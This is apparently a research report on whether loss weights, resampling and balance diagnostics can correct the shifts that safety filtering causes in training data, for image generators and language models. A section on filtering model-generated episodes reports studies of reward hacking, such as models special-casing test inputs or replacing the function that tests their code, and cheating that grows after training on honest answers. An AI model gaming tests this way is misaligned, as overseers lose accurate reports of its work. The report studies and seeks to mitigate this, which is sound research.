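In a medical study, the weights enter an average, so a patient with a weight of 2 counts exactly twice. When a developer puts them into the training loss of a large network, their effect is less direct. A weight changes how much an item affects the network's parameter updates, but what the network learns also depends on how long it trains and whether it can fit every item regardless of the weights.

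### How the effect faded in classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photos of each. They reduced one class's weight by factors of up to 256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test photos the network labelled as dogs. The differences then faded, and with most of the weights, the final network behaved like one trained without weighting.

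One of their experiments closely resembles a filter. They removed part of one class, then reduced the other class's weight by the same factor. The removal shifted the network's predictions towards the larger class, and reweighting did not reverse the shift.

Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, so stopping early preserves some of the weights' effect. L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, also preserves some of it, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2, because how much the weights count would then depend on a setting unrelated to the target distribution.

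### Why the weights cancel out

These classifiers could label every training photo correctly. Once a classifier does so, it can always lower its loss further by becoming more confident, so its parameters keep growing. The loss on each photo shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow, while the photo's weight only multiplies that loss by a constant.

Suppose a cat lies at –1 on a line and a dog at 1, and the classifier puts its boundary at b. Let s be its confidence, and let the loss on each animal be exp(–s × distance from the boundary). If the dog has a weight of 100, the total loss is

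100 · exp(–s(1 – b)) + exp(–s(1 + b))

For a given s, this is smallest at b = –ln(100)/(2s). When s is 5, the boundary is at –0.46, well towards the cat. When s is 50, it is at –0.05, close to the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier on separable data ends up at the same boundary whatever the weights. Their bound on the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving it requires squaring that number. They also studied data that no linear boundary can separate, where the classifier has to make some errors and the weights permanently affect which ones.

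Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blamed the exponential shape of the loss. If the loss falls like 1/distance instead, the boundary in the example stays at –0.82 however large s becomes. On image datasets, their version of the loss beat weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, by up to 9% in test accuracy. In their theoretical analysis, the weights that worked were roughly the cubes of the ordinary density ratios, so weights that are right for estimating an average may be wrong for training a classifier.

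Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to very wide networks and to weights that change during training but settle at fixed values above zero. They found that L2 regularization matters only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. In their theory, the final model depends on the training items and the starting point. Putting harmless items back can therefore change the model even when reweighting would not.

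Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) later explained the early benefit in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order of learning but not the end point.

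### Why a generative model has to compromise

A photo in the cats and dogs experiment has one correct label. A generative model has no single correct output, so it has to divide its probability among many possible ones. In OpenAI's toy dataset, filtering left two-thirds cats and one-third dogs, and the correct weights were 0.75 and 1.5. If the model draws a dog with probability m, its weighted loss is

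–(2/3)(0.75) ln(1 – m) – (1/3)(1.5) ln m

Both coefficients equal one half, so the weighted loss is smallest at m = 0.5, while the unweighted loss would be smallest at m = 1/3. The weighted loss can't fall below about 0.69, however confident the model becomes. This is like the inseparable data that Xu and colleagues studied, where the weights have a permanent effect.

Training on each item about once also helps, because the model cannot memorise an item before first training on it. Findings from many passes through a small dataset may not apply to this kind of training. For example, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularization, on language models with a billion parameters. Removing it sped up training on 96 billion tokens used once, but severely damaged standard language models trained 96 times on 1 billion tokens.

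Weights can still fail to change what a model generates for a particular prompt. An image generator learns which images go with a caption, so weighting changes the proportions for that caption only if the weights differ among that caption's images. Suppose the filtered data contain 100 images captioned "a ceo", 95 of men and 5 of women. With weights of 1 for men and 3 for women, women make up 15 of a weighted total of 110, or 14%. If the source classifier detects only that these are office portraits and gives all 100 a weight of 1.5, the caption counts for more in training but women stay at 5% of its images.

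Similarly, if every document that begins in a certain way has the same weight, a sufficiently flexible language model will continue that opening as it would have without weights. Developers should therefore check balance within important captions or contexts as well as across the whole dataset.

### Evidence from training language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that loss weights matter in large-scale training, in *Beyond Data Schedule*. They trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven-eighths general knowledge and one-eighth mathematics. In one run, they doubled the weight of mathematics relative to knowledge after a warm-up period, without changing the data. Scores rose from 27.7% to 38.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 31.4% to 32.3% on the MMLU knowledge test.

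They then tested a rule that sets the weights automatically from the current loss in each subject. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens that also included code, the rule raised the GSM8K score by 17 points compared with equal weights. Most of their results come from single runs, but a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

These experiments show that weights can have a large effect on a model that is far from fitting every token, but not that weights can restore a distribution. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave each broad subject one weight and aimed for higher test scores, whereas a developer correcting a filter gives different weights to individual items and wants particular proportions in the output. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a large generative model on safety-filtered data with and without such weights and measured those proportions.

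The published measurements of outputs come from smaller models, such as the face generators that Choi and colleagues trained. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) uses the same density ratios to weight the loss of a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. In principle, a model trained with this weighted loss learns the unbiased distribution if the ratios are right.

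### Reweighting and rewriting during fine-tuning

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more discouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) to try to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They trained each model on 64,000 examples, using each example once.

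They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would affect a chosen behaviour. For each model, they picked the 1,600 examples predicted to most encourage declining and the 1,600 predicted to most discourage it. In separate runs, they doubled one group's weight, deleted the group, or kept its questions and rewrote its answers. They retrained from the same base model each time, with the data in the same order.

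Doubling the weights and deleting examples both had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights and numbers of examples produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers to decline the question worked much better. Rewriting the more effective of the two groups of examples raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined by 14 to 21 percentage points, while rewriting randomly chosen examples raised it by no more than 5.5 points.

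Luo and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on two safety tests, where higher means safer. "Encouraging" examples are those the influence functions predicted would strengthen refusal.

| Change to the examples | Predicted effect on refusal | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2% | 84.1% |
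| Double the weight of encouraging examples | Stronger | 77.9% | 81.6% |
| Double the weight of discouraging examples | Weaker | 78.4% | 86.3% |
| Delete encouraging examples | Weaker | 78.4% | 82.5% |
| Delete discouraging examples | Stronger | 78.4% | 82.5% |
| Rewrite encouraging examples as refusals | Stronger | 88.0% | 85.9% |
| Rewrite encouraging examples as compliance | Weaker | 33.4% | 41.6% |

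Rewriting the answers in random examples to comply lowered the WildJailbreak score almost as much, to 34.6%. Much of the effect on that test therefore came from the new answers rather than from the choice of examples. Rewriting answers as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The study leaves open whether weights can correct a filter. Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the examples raises their share of the total weight only to 4.9%. Deleting them also had little effect, so a filter that removed these examples would have left little for weights to correct. Luo and colleagues also chose examples for their predicted influence on one behaviour, not to restore a distribution, and they studied fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

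The result gives good reason to doubt that moderate weights will fix a specific behaviour. For example, if filtering makes a chat model worse at answering harmless medical questions, writing good answers to such questions will probably help more than doubling the weight of the few examples that remain.

### Multiplying the loss or repeating the item

A developer can sample an item four times as often instead of multiplying its loss by 4. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed that both methods update the model in the same direction on average. But models train on small random batches, and the two methods can differ greatly in how much the updates vary from batch to batch.

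In one of their examples, a group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, so each of its members in the data needs a weight of 6. As with the beach images, the model learns about the group in rare, very large steps under weighting and in frequent steps of ordinary size under resampling.

The paper's toy problem has two solutions where training could settle, and the better one suits the underrepresented group. The paper's stability conditions imply that training can stay at the better solution only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is at most 2 with resampling. With weighting, the limit is 2 divided by the weight, so larger weights require smaller learning rates. The weight here is 6, which makes the limit about 0.33. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weighted run jumped to the worse solution, while the resampled run stayed near the better one.

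Large models usually train with safeguards against such jumps. One is gradient clipping, which shrinks any unusually large step. Clipping makes training more stable, but if the weights are causing the large steps, it also acts as a hidden cap on the weights.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, compared resampling with weighting for training data in which some languages are much rarer than others. They found that sampling rare languages heavily speeds up learning but risks overfitting, so they proposed starting with heavy resampling and gradually reducing it. A developer who did this after filtering would finish training on a mix closer to the filtered data than to the target.

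### Bringing back duplicates

Repeating items also undoes some of developers' work to prevent memorization. OpenAI found that predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images. It generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data, compared them with the originals, and found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the dataset. One set of near-duplicates showed the same clock at different times.

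OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. The new model reproduced no training images in the same test, and human evaluators slightly preferred its output. The beach images in the earlier example would have to be sampled 85 times as often, which would bring back the repetition that OpenAI had removed.

Multiplying the loss may not avoid this risk. OpenAI described a doubled loss as "emulating" a repeated image, and when the learning rate is low, one large step has much the same effect as several small ones. OpenAI did not say whether the models in its memorization test used weights. A developer who uses either method should therefore check whether the model reproduces its most heavily weighted images.

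Removing duplicates can also change the mix of the data, so developers should remove them from both datasets before training the source classifier. If they deduplicate only the filtered data, the unfiltered data will still contain hundreds of copies of the clock, and the classifier will give the one copy left in the filtered data a large weight.

A third option is to discard some of the common items instead of repeating the rare ones. The developer keeps each item with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the cats and dogs dataset, this keeps all 125 dogs and about 125 of the 250 cats. This method avoids duplicates and large steps. Byrd and Lipton suggested sub-sampling as an alternative to weighting when the dataset is large enough. However, it suits only mild corrections, because it discards three-quarters of the data if the weights average 1 and the largest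 is 4.

### What OpenAI's fine-tuned model shows

OpenAI reports that fine-tuning with the weights brought the filtered model closer to the unfiltered one on known biased prompts, but it gives no measurements. This is its only evidence about a trained model, and it suggests that the weights had an effect, as the argument about generative models predicts.

The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI did not report a control model with the same amount of extra training but no weights, so some of the change could have come from the extra training. It also chose the prompts because they had shown bias. If it judged them from a few images each, some would have looked less biased the second time by chance.

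Fine-tuning is also usually short, and weights affect classifiers most early in training. A generative model should keep more of that effect than a classifier would, but OpenAI's result doesn't show that it would last through a full training run.

The keyword counts can't fill this gap, because a model that generates images from captions also has to learn what to show when a caption doesn't mention gender. For "a ceo", what it learns depends on the weighted mix of men and women among images with similar captions, and OpenAI did not report that mix.

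## Filtering model-generated training episodes

Developers also filter text that their own models write. In the later stages of training, a developer has a model attempt each prompt several times, then trains it on some of the attempts. Each attempt, with its reasoning, answer and score, is an episode. The developer may drop episodes that involve reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. On a coding problem, for example, a model can write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

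In rejection sampling, the lab filters the model's attempts, then fine-tunes the model on those that pass. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In reinforcement learning, the model writes new attempts throughout training, and the lab can leave flagged ones out of each update.

### Counting keep rates

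Suppose a model attempts each of 200 coding prompts ten times. Half the prompts have faulty tests that invite cheating, and only 2 of the 10 attempts at each of these survive the filter. For each of the other 100 prompts, 9 of 10 survive. The prompts with faulty tests account for 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts but only 200 of the 1,100 survivors, so their share falls from 50% to 18%.

The lab can correct this without a source classifier because it knows how many attempts it made at each prompt and how many passed the filter. With web images, a keep probability between 0 and 1 made sense only for a group of similar images. Here, the attempts at a single prompt form the group. Even if the filter applies a fixed rule, the model's attempts vary at random, so each new attempt could pass or fail.

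The overall keep rate is 0.55, so the formula r/e gives survivors from the faulty prompts a weight of 0.55/0.2 = 2.75 and the others 0.55/0.9 = 0.61. Each group then counts as 550, which restores the 50% share. The lab can get the same result by giving every prompt a total weight of 1 and dividing it among its survivors, so each survivor gets 1/2 if its prompt is faulty and 1/9 otherwise. If three of a faulty prompt's attempts survive instead of two, each gets 1/3 and the prompt still counts once.

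Keeping one random survivor per prompt also restores the 50% share, but it discards 900 of the 1,100 answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, mentions this method as an optional step in rejection sampling and notes that such choices are poorly documented in the literature.

The target is also easier to choose than it was for images. The lab selected the prompts and the filter removes cheating attempts, so the original mix of prompts is usually a sensible target. Equal weights can still be risky because the filter misses some cheating. Suppose it catches 98% of cheating, and the model cheats in 990 of 1,000 attempts at one prompt. About 20 cheating answers survive alongside 10 honest ones, so two-thirds of that prompt's weight goes to cheating. Repairing such a prompt's tests is better than raising its weight.

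### Prompts that lose every attempt

If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of surviving, the chance that none of the ten survive is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. About 11 of the 100 faulty prompts would therefore have no surviving attempts. The lab could raise the weights of the other 89 to restore the group's share, but the 11 missing prompts would still contribute nothing. The table shows how often this happens at other keep rates.

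| Keep rate | All 5 attempts fail | All 10 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | Almost never |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 37% |

More attempts can close these gaps, because they are practical rather than structural. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) drops a prompt after five failed attempts and reports how many prompts it dropped. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) allows more attempts on harder mathematics problems, for example 2, then 10, then 100.

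Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured how far such filtering shifted MetaMathQA, a dataset whose developers sampled answers to competition problems and kept the correct ones. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original set, but 51.1% of them had no surviving answer, and the group supplied only 10.5% of all the answers. This filter checked for wrong answers rather than cheating, but it changed the mix of prompts in the same way.

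Tong and colleagues then kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct answers or reached a limit on attempts. Compared with ordinary rejection sampling at the same dataset size, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.2% to 38.7% for Llama3-8B and from 34.3% to 37.4% for Mistral-7B. Two models that were already stronger at mathematics gained less than a point. The mix of prompts can therefore affect the trained model, although these gains came from sampling new answers rather than reweighting existing ones.

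Ensuring only that every hard problem had at least one answer did little to improve scores on hard problems. Giving a large weight to a single surviving answer may therefore be a poor substitute for having many different answers. But collecting those answers can take a lot of computing. Tong and colleagues needed about 150 million attempts and 160 days on one A100 processor to get the intended number of answers for more than 95% of the problems.

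### How filtering changes the objective

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the same shift in terms of what training optimises. Let d(x) be the share of prompt x in the original mix, and suppose a filter keeps prompts with probability proportional to w(x). The model then trains on a mix proportional to

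w(x) · d(x)

This is the earlier formula for the filtered distribution, with prompts in place of images. Training maximises the average reward over this new mix of prompts, unless the lab corrects for the change.

Gholipour and colleagues mainly discuss filters that skip prompts because they are too easy or too hard for the model. The keep rates of these filters change as the model learns, and so does the keep rate of a filter for cheating. A lab that counts the episodes that pass only once and reuses the resulting weights will soon be using outdated rates. If the lab removes a prompt permanently, it also can't see whether the model later gets worse at that prompt.

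Papers often confuse three claims about a method: that it provably preserves the original objective, that it correctly optimises a changed one, and that it kept test scores up in the cases researchers tried. Most results on filtering support only the last claim.

Prompt weights can also have no effect in reinforcement learning. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with those of other attempts at the same prompt. If all the scores are equal, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even with a weight of 4.5. For a prompt that the model solves nine times out of ten, all the scores are equal in 43% of groups of eight attempts and 82% of groups of two. A filter that leaves few attempts per prompt can therefore also remove the learning signal from those that remain.

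Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that a changing mix of prompts can also distort a measurement. They studied a small model that learned multiplication from a checker that accepted some wrong answers. In the idealised case, training works as a pure filter and doesn't change the proportions among each prompt's accepted answers. The share of wrong answers among all accepted answers still rose by 5.7 percentage points, because some prompts came to supply more of the accepted answers. Calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging across prompts removed this apparent increase.

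Real training differs from pure filtering because all prompts share the model's parameters, so training on one prompt can change what the model does on others. When the filter accepted a particular wrong answer on only one of 64 prompts, the average share of wrong answers among accepted ones fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16%, though this varied widely between runs. The mix of prompts can therefore affect the model's behavior even on prompts that the filter didn't thin out.

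### Cheating after training on honest answers

Restoring the mix of prompts doesn't change what the surviving answers contain. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) found that training only on honest answers can make a model cheat more. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

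The researchers built a training set of 146 honest answers. They used a language model to detect cheating, then checked the answers by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the system prompt removed, it cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the system prompt in during training, cheating fell.

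The reasoning before the honest code probably explains much of the increase. Half of these reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. One trace described a possible workaround for the wrong test but ended in a correct function.

A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested that the mix of problems also contributed to the effect. If filtering mainly removes problems where models readily cheat, the remaining answers come from problems where models may talk about cheating but usually don't do it. Training on that talk could push the model towards cheating. The commenter predicted, with 80% confidence, that using one honest answer per problem would at least halve the part of the effect that carried over to other models.

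The researchers replied that they had already sampled this way. They generated ten answers to each problem and picked one of the honest ones at random, skipping a problem only if the model cheated in all ten. Every remaining problem therefore had the same weight, and cheating still rose, so unequal numbers of honest answers per problem can't have caused the result. The mix of problems could have shifted only through the skipped ones. A problem is skipped 11% of the time if the model cheats in 80% of its answers to it, but only 0.1% of the time if it cheats in half. The commenter's explanation therefore remains possible for problems where the model almost always cheats.

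A prompt weight can't remove the suspicious reasoning either, because all the surviving answers to a prompt get the same weight, just as images with the same features do. The weight increases the influence of an honest answer with suspicious reasoning as much as that of one without it.

Training on the same 146 answers also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it. The experiment covered one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers said that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the effect in reverse to reduce misbehaviour. The method generates answers with prompts that discourage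 misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompts had permitted it.

Sometimes the answers that survive filtering carry a trait that no reader could find. In research on "subliminal learning", a model whose system prompt says it loves cats writes sequences of numbers, and researchers filter out any reference to cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes how a copy of the original model fine-tuned on those numbers can still pick up the preference. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits can also pass through filtered code and reasoning, though some researchers attribute the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that takes less compute. The prompts in the training data have nothing to do with cats, so reweighting them would not address the cause.

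*Steering RL Training* reports a similar limit in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without countermeasures, the trained model cheated 79% of the time. Using a perfect detector to drop every cheating attempt reduced this to 0.9%, while penalising those attempts reduced it to about zero. The filter had let through correct answers that also replaced the test function, and the model replaced the function more often as training went on.

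With less accurate detectors, four of the runs that dropped flagged attempts ended with cheating above 20%, compared with one of the runs that used penalties, but dropping attempts harmed coding ability slightly less. kalomaze argues more generally, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, that leaving an attempt out puts no pressure on the model to avoid it. The choice can affect more than coding, since MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reward hacking learned in production training can lead to broader misalignment. Penalties based on an accurate detector reduced that misalignment.

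### Why weighting whole answers is harder

A lab could try to correct the answers themselves by weighting each one separately. In the experiment with honest answers, a natural target would be what the model writes without the system prompt. A lab with full access to the model can compute each token's probability with and without that prompt, so it doesn't need a classifier. Apart from the filter's own effect, the weight for an answer of T tokens is the product of the ratios between these probabilities:

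weight = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T

Each ratio averages 1 over the available data, but small variations multiply. If the ratios are independent and equally variable, the average of a product is the product of the averages. The formula from Chen and colleagues for the average squared weight follows:

average of weight² = (1 + χ²)^T

Here χ² is the variance of a single token's ratio. If each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, χ² is 0.01. The table shows how this small variation affects the effective sample size, defined as before, of a set of 100,000 answers.

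| Tokens per answer | Average squared weight | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 37,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 5 |

At 1,000 tokens, a typical answer has a weight of about 0.007, and a few answers account for most of the total weight. These numbers are only illustrative because real tokens are not independent, but long reasoning traces can easily exceed 1,000 tokens. Prompt weights avoid this problem because they depend on how many attempts survived filtering, regardless of answer length.

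Chen and colleagues describe several compromises used in language-model training. One gives each token or each turn of a conversation its own weight. Another takes the T-th root of the product of all T token weights, which keeps weights close to 1. A 1,000-token answer with a correct weight of 148 would then get a weight of only 1.005, which removes almost all of the correction. These methods can make training more stable, but the weighted data no longer match the original target.

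The lab could avoid the large weights by picking, from each prompt's ten attempts, an honest answer whose reasoning doesn't mention the tests. In a reply to the commenter, ariana_azarbal predicted that if this halved such mentions, the increase in cheating would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. The lab would still take one answer per prompt, so the mix of prompts would change only where none of the ten attempts qualified, and the lab could count those prompts.

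## Diagnostics that a lab could run and publish

A lab can publish counts like these, and the results of nearly every check that medical researchers run on propensity weights, without releasing any training data. Most of the checks need only the weights, a list of features and a sample from the target distribution. The medical thresholds don't always apply, because a medical study usually compares two sizeable groups of patients, while a safety filter usually removes a small part of a very large dataset.

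### Standardized differences

The first check compares each important feature's average in the weighted data with its average in the target. Austin and Stuart (2015), in *Moving towards best practice when using inverse probability of treatment weighting (IPTW)*, recommend the standardized difference, which divides the gap by the feature's typical spread so that features in different units become comparable. They compare treated with untreated patients. For a filtered dataset, the formula becomes

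d = (mean in the weighted data – mean in the target) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where s₁² and s₂² are the feature's variances in the two datasets. If a share p of items has some yes-or-no feature, its variance is p(1 – p). In the beach dataset where the filter removed 60% of the beach images of each gender, beaches fell from 15% of the data to 6.6%, so d is –0.27 without weights. The weights based on beaches bring it to zero.

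By convention, medical researchers usually treat a difference of less than 0.1 in either direction as negligible. Austin and Stuart say there is no consensus on this limit, and Granger, Watkins and colleagues (2020), in *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics*, call it arbitrary, because imbalance matters more for features that strongly predict the outcome. *Using Directly Observed Therapy (DOT) for latent tuberculosis treatment*, a study of 274 homeless adults, set its limit at 0.15 and so accepted a weighted difference of 0.13 in the share of Black patients. *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents*, a study in Kenya and Nigeria, used 0.1 and reported a difference of 0.11 in household size as slightly too large.

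For a filter that removes little, even 0.1 is far too lenient. If the filter keeps a share r of the data, then

mean in filtered data – mean in unfiltered data = (1 – r) · (mean of survivors – mean of removed items)

With r = 0.95, as for DALL·E 2, the surviving and removed images would have to differ by about two standard deviations for d to reach 0.1. The 14% fall that OpenAI found for "woman" would leave d below 0.1 unless the word appeared in about a third of all captions. A feature found in fewer than 0.5% of items can disappear and still leave d below 0.1. Labs should therefore also publish each feature's share of the weighted data divided by its share of the target. This ratio is 0 if the feature has vanished and 1 if the weights have fully restored it.

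Significance tests are a poor substitute, although they were the most common check in the papers that Granger and colleagues reviewed. Their results depend on sample size. With 10 million images on each side, a harmless fall from 50% to 49.9% is highly significant. With 200 on each side, even a fall from 50% to 42% is not significant.

Weighting can match the average of each feature without matching how often features occur together. In the earlier example of entropy balancing, the weights restored the overall shares of women and beaches but left women on beaches at 8% of the data instead of 10%. The ratio of those shares is 0.8, but d is only –0.07. Austin and Stuart recommend checking the products of pairs of features, and the squares of continuous ones, in the same way as single features. They did this for 9,107 heart attack patients, comparing those who left hospital with a prescription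 for beta-blockers with those who didn't. Before weighting, 18 of 24 features differed by more than 0.1, as did about three-quarters of the 55 products. After weighting with a simple logistic regression, the largest differences were 0.021 for a single feature and 0.023 for a product. A more flexible model reduced them to 0.017 and 0.014.

For continuous features such as document length, researchers also divide one group's variance by the other's. The limits for this ratio vary even more. The study in Kenya and Nigeria accepted ratios from 0.80 to 1.25, while *Impact of training and digital extension services on agricultural technology adoption*, a study of rice farmers, accepted 0.5 to 2. The rice study's weighted ratio for land area was 0.70 in one comparison, which would have failed the stricter rule.

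### Plots of balance and keep probabilities

A Love plot gives each feature its own row and marks the size of its standardized difference before and after weighting, usually with a line at 0.1. It shows which features became better balanced after weighting and which became worse. After a safety filter, it's better to plot the ratio of shares on a logarithmic scale with a line at 1, because changes in rare features then show up as clearly as changes in common ones.

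For continuous features, Austin and Stuart suggest boxplots and cumulative curves. The boxplots worked badly for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, because a few extreme values squeezed the boxes too much to compare them. Cumulative curves don't have this problem, and the largest vertical gap between two curves can be reported as a single number. For the heart patients, the largest gap for any feature fell from 0.164 to 0.027 with the simple model and 0.020 with the flexible one.

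A second kind of plot shows the estimated keep probabilities. Since the weight is r/e, the developer can recover e by dividing r by the weight, then draw one histogram for surviving items and another for removed ones. Liu and colleagues describe the same plot for treated and untreated patients as the usual way to judge overlap. Karim advises researchers to always report the plot, the share of scores outside a range chosen in advance, and the rule for handling those scores, with the reason for it. A filtered dataset needs only the lower limit of that range. In Karim's study of smokers, the range was 0.025 to 0.975, which limits inverse weights to 40. All the scores lay between 0.044 and 0.759, so the rule changed nothing.

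The histograms also help identify a useless source classifier. If it has learned nothing, both histograms have a single spike at r. If it has learned the filter's exact rule, the survivors are all at 1 and the removed items are all at 0. Useful weights come from a classifier between these extremes. Some estimates may also exceed 1, and the share of items where this happens is worth publishing because a probability can't exceed 1, so such estimates mean that the classifier is poorly calibrated.

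Karim warns that a plot of a single score can't show whether every region of the data contains both groups. In the earlier example, the classifier couldn't distinguish breastfeeding photos from other photos of mothers and babies, so all of them had an estimated keep probability of 0.7. The histogram would have shown no problem even though the filter had removed every breastfeeding photo.

### The weights and the effective sample size

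The study in Kenya and Nigeria summarizes its weights in one line, giving a median of 1.87, a 99th percentile of 4.54 and a maximum of 6.83 for the pooled data. A lab with 100 million images should add a higher percentile, because a million images would have weights above the 99th percentile.

Austin and Stuart repeat Cole and Hernán's advice to report the mean and standard deviation of the stabilized weights. The mean should be close to 1. For the heart patients, these numbers were nearly the same for both models (means of 1.002 and 1.001, standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.30), so only the balance checks gave a reason to prefer the flexible one.

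If the lab caps its weights, it should publish the cap, the share of items that the cap affects and the share of the target that it discards. It should also give the effective sample size for the whole dataset and for each important group, next to the number of items that survived filtering. Medical researchers have no agreed minimum for the effective sample size, but engineers who train language models have suggested one.

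### Metrics already in the verl library

The suggestion comes from verl, a software library for reinforcement learning with language models. In this kind of training, one program often writes the model's answers while another computes the updates. The two programs can give different probabilities for the same token because of differences in numerical precision or an out-of-date copy of the model. verl divides one probability by the other to get a weight, and it can log statistics about these weights throughout training, whether or not it applies them.

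Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, gives example code that warns the user when a statistic passes a certain level.

| Statistic | What it measures | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | Average ratio of the two probabilities | Below 0.5 or above 2 |
| Standard deviation | Spread of the weights | Above 1 |
| Effective sample size | Share of the batch, from 0 to 1 | Below 0.3 |
| KL divergence | Average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities | Above 0.1 in either direction |
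| Chi-squared divergence (χ²) | Average squared weight, minus 1 | Above 1 |

Li gives no basis for these warning levels, and they are inconsistent. When the weights average 1, their standard deviation is the square root of χ², and the effective sample size is 1/(1 + χ²) of the batch. The warnings for the standard deviation and χ² therefore both begin when the effective sample size falls to 0.5 of the batch, well before its own warning level of 0.3.

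The figures also depend on whether they describe tokens or whole answers. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) defines χ² for both. In the earlier example, each token's ratio was equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. For tokens, χ² is 0.01 and the effective sample size is 99% of the batch, so none of the warnings would appear, but χ² is about 21,000 for whole answers of 1,000 tokens.

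Li lists data filtering among the uses of these tools, but the weights come only from token probabilities. If the two programs agree perfectly but a filter for cheating drops half the answers, every weight is still 1 and all the statistics look ideal. To detect the change in the mix of prompts, the lab would have to add each prompt's keep rate. The library is still a useful precedent because it records these numbers automatically, and Li advises users to check them before turning on any correction.

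### A second classifier

One test can cover many features at once. The developer trains a new classifier to tell the weighted data from the target, using items that were not used to fit the source classifier. If it does no better than chance, the two datasets match in every respect that the classifier can detect. Granger and colleagues describe a medical precedent. They advise against using the c statistic to judge a propensity model except after matching, when a value close to 0.5 indicates that the matched groups are balanced, though they don't say how close it has to be.

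After a light filter, a c statistic close to 0.5 is too easy to achieve. On unweighted data, even a classifier that applies the filter's exact rule has a c statistic of only 1 – r/2, which is also its maximum accuracy. For DALL·E 2 this is about 0.525, so the data would have seemed almost balanced before OpenAI corrected anything.

The table gives the highest c statistic that each of three second classifiers could reach in the beach dataset where the filter removed 60% of the beach images of each gender.

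| Weights under test | Second classifier sees only gender | Sees only whether there is a beach | Sees both and knows the filter's exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| Based on gender | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.553 |
| Based on beaches | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.583 |

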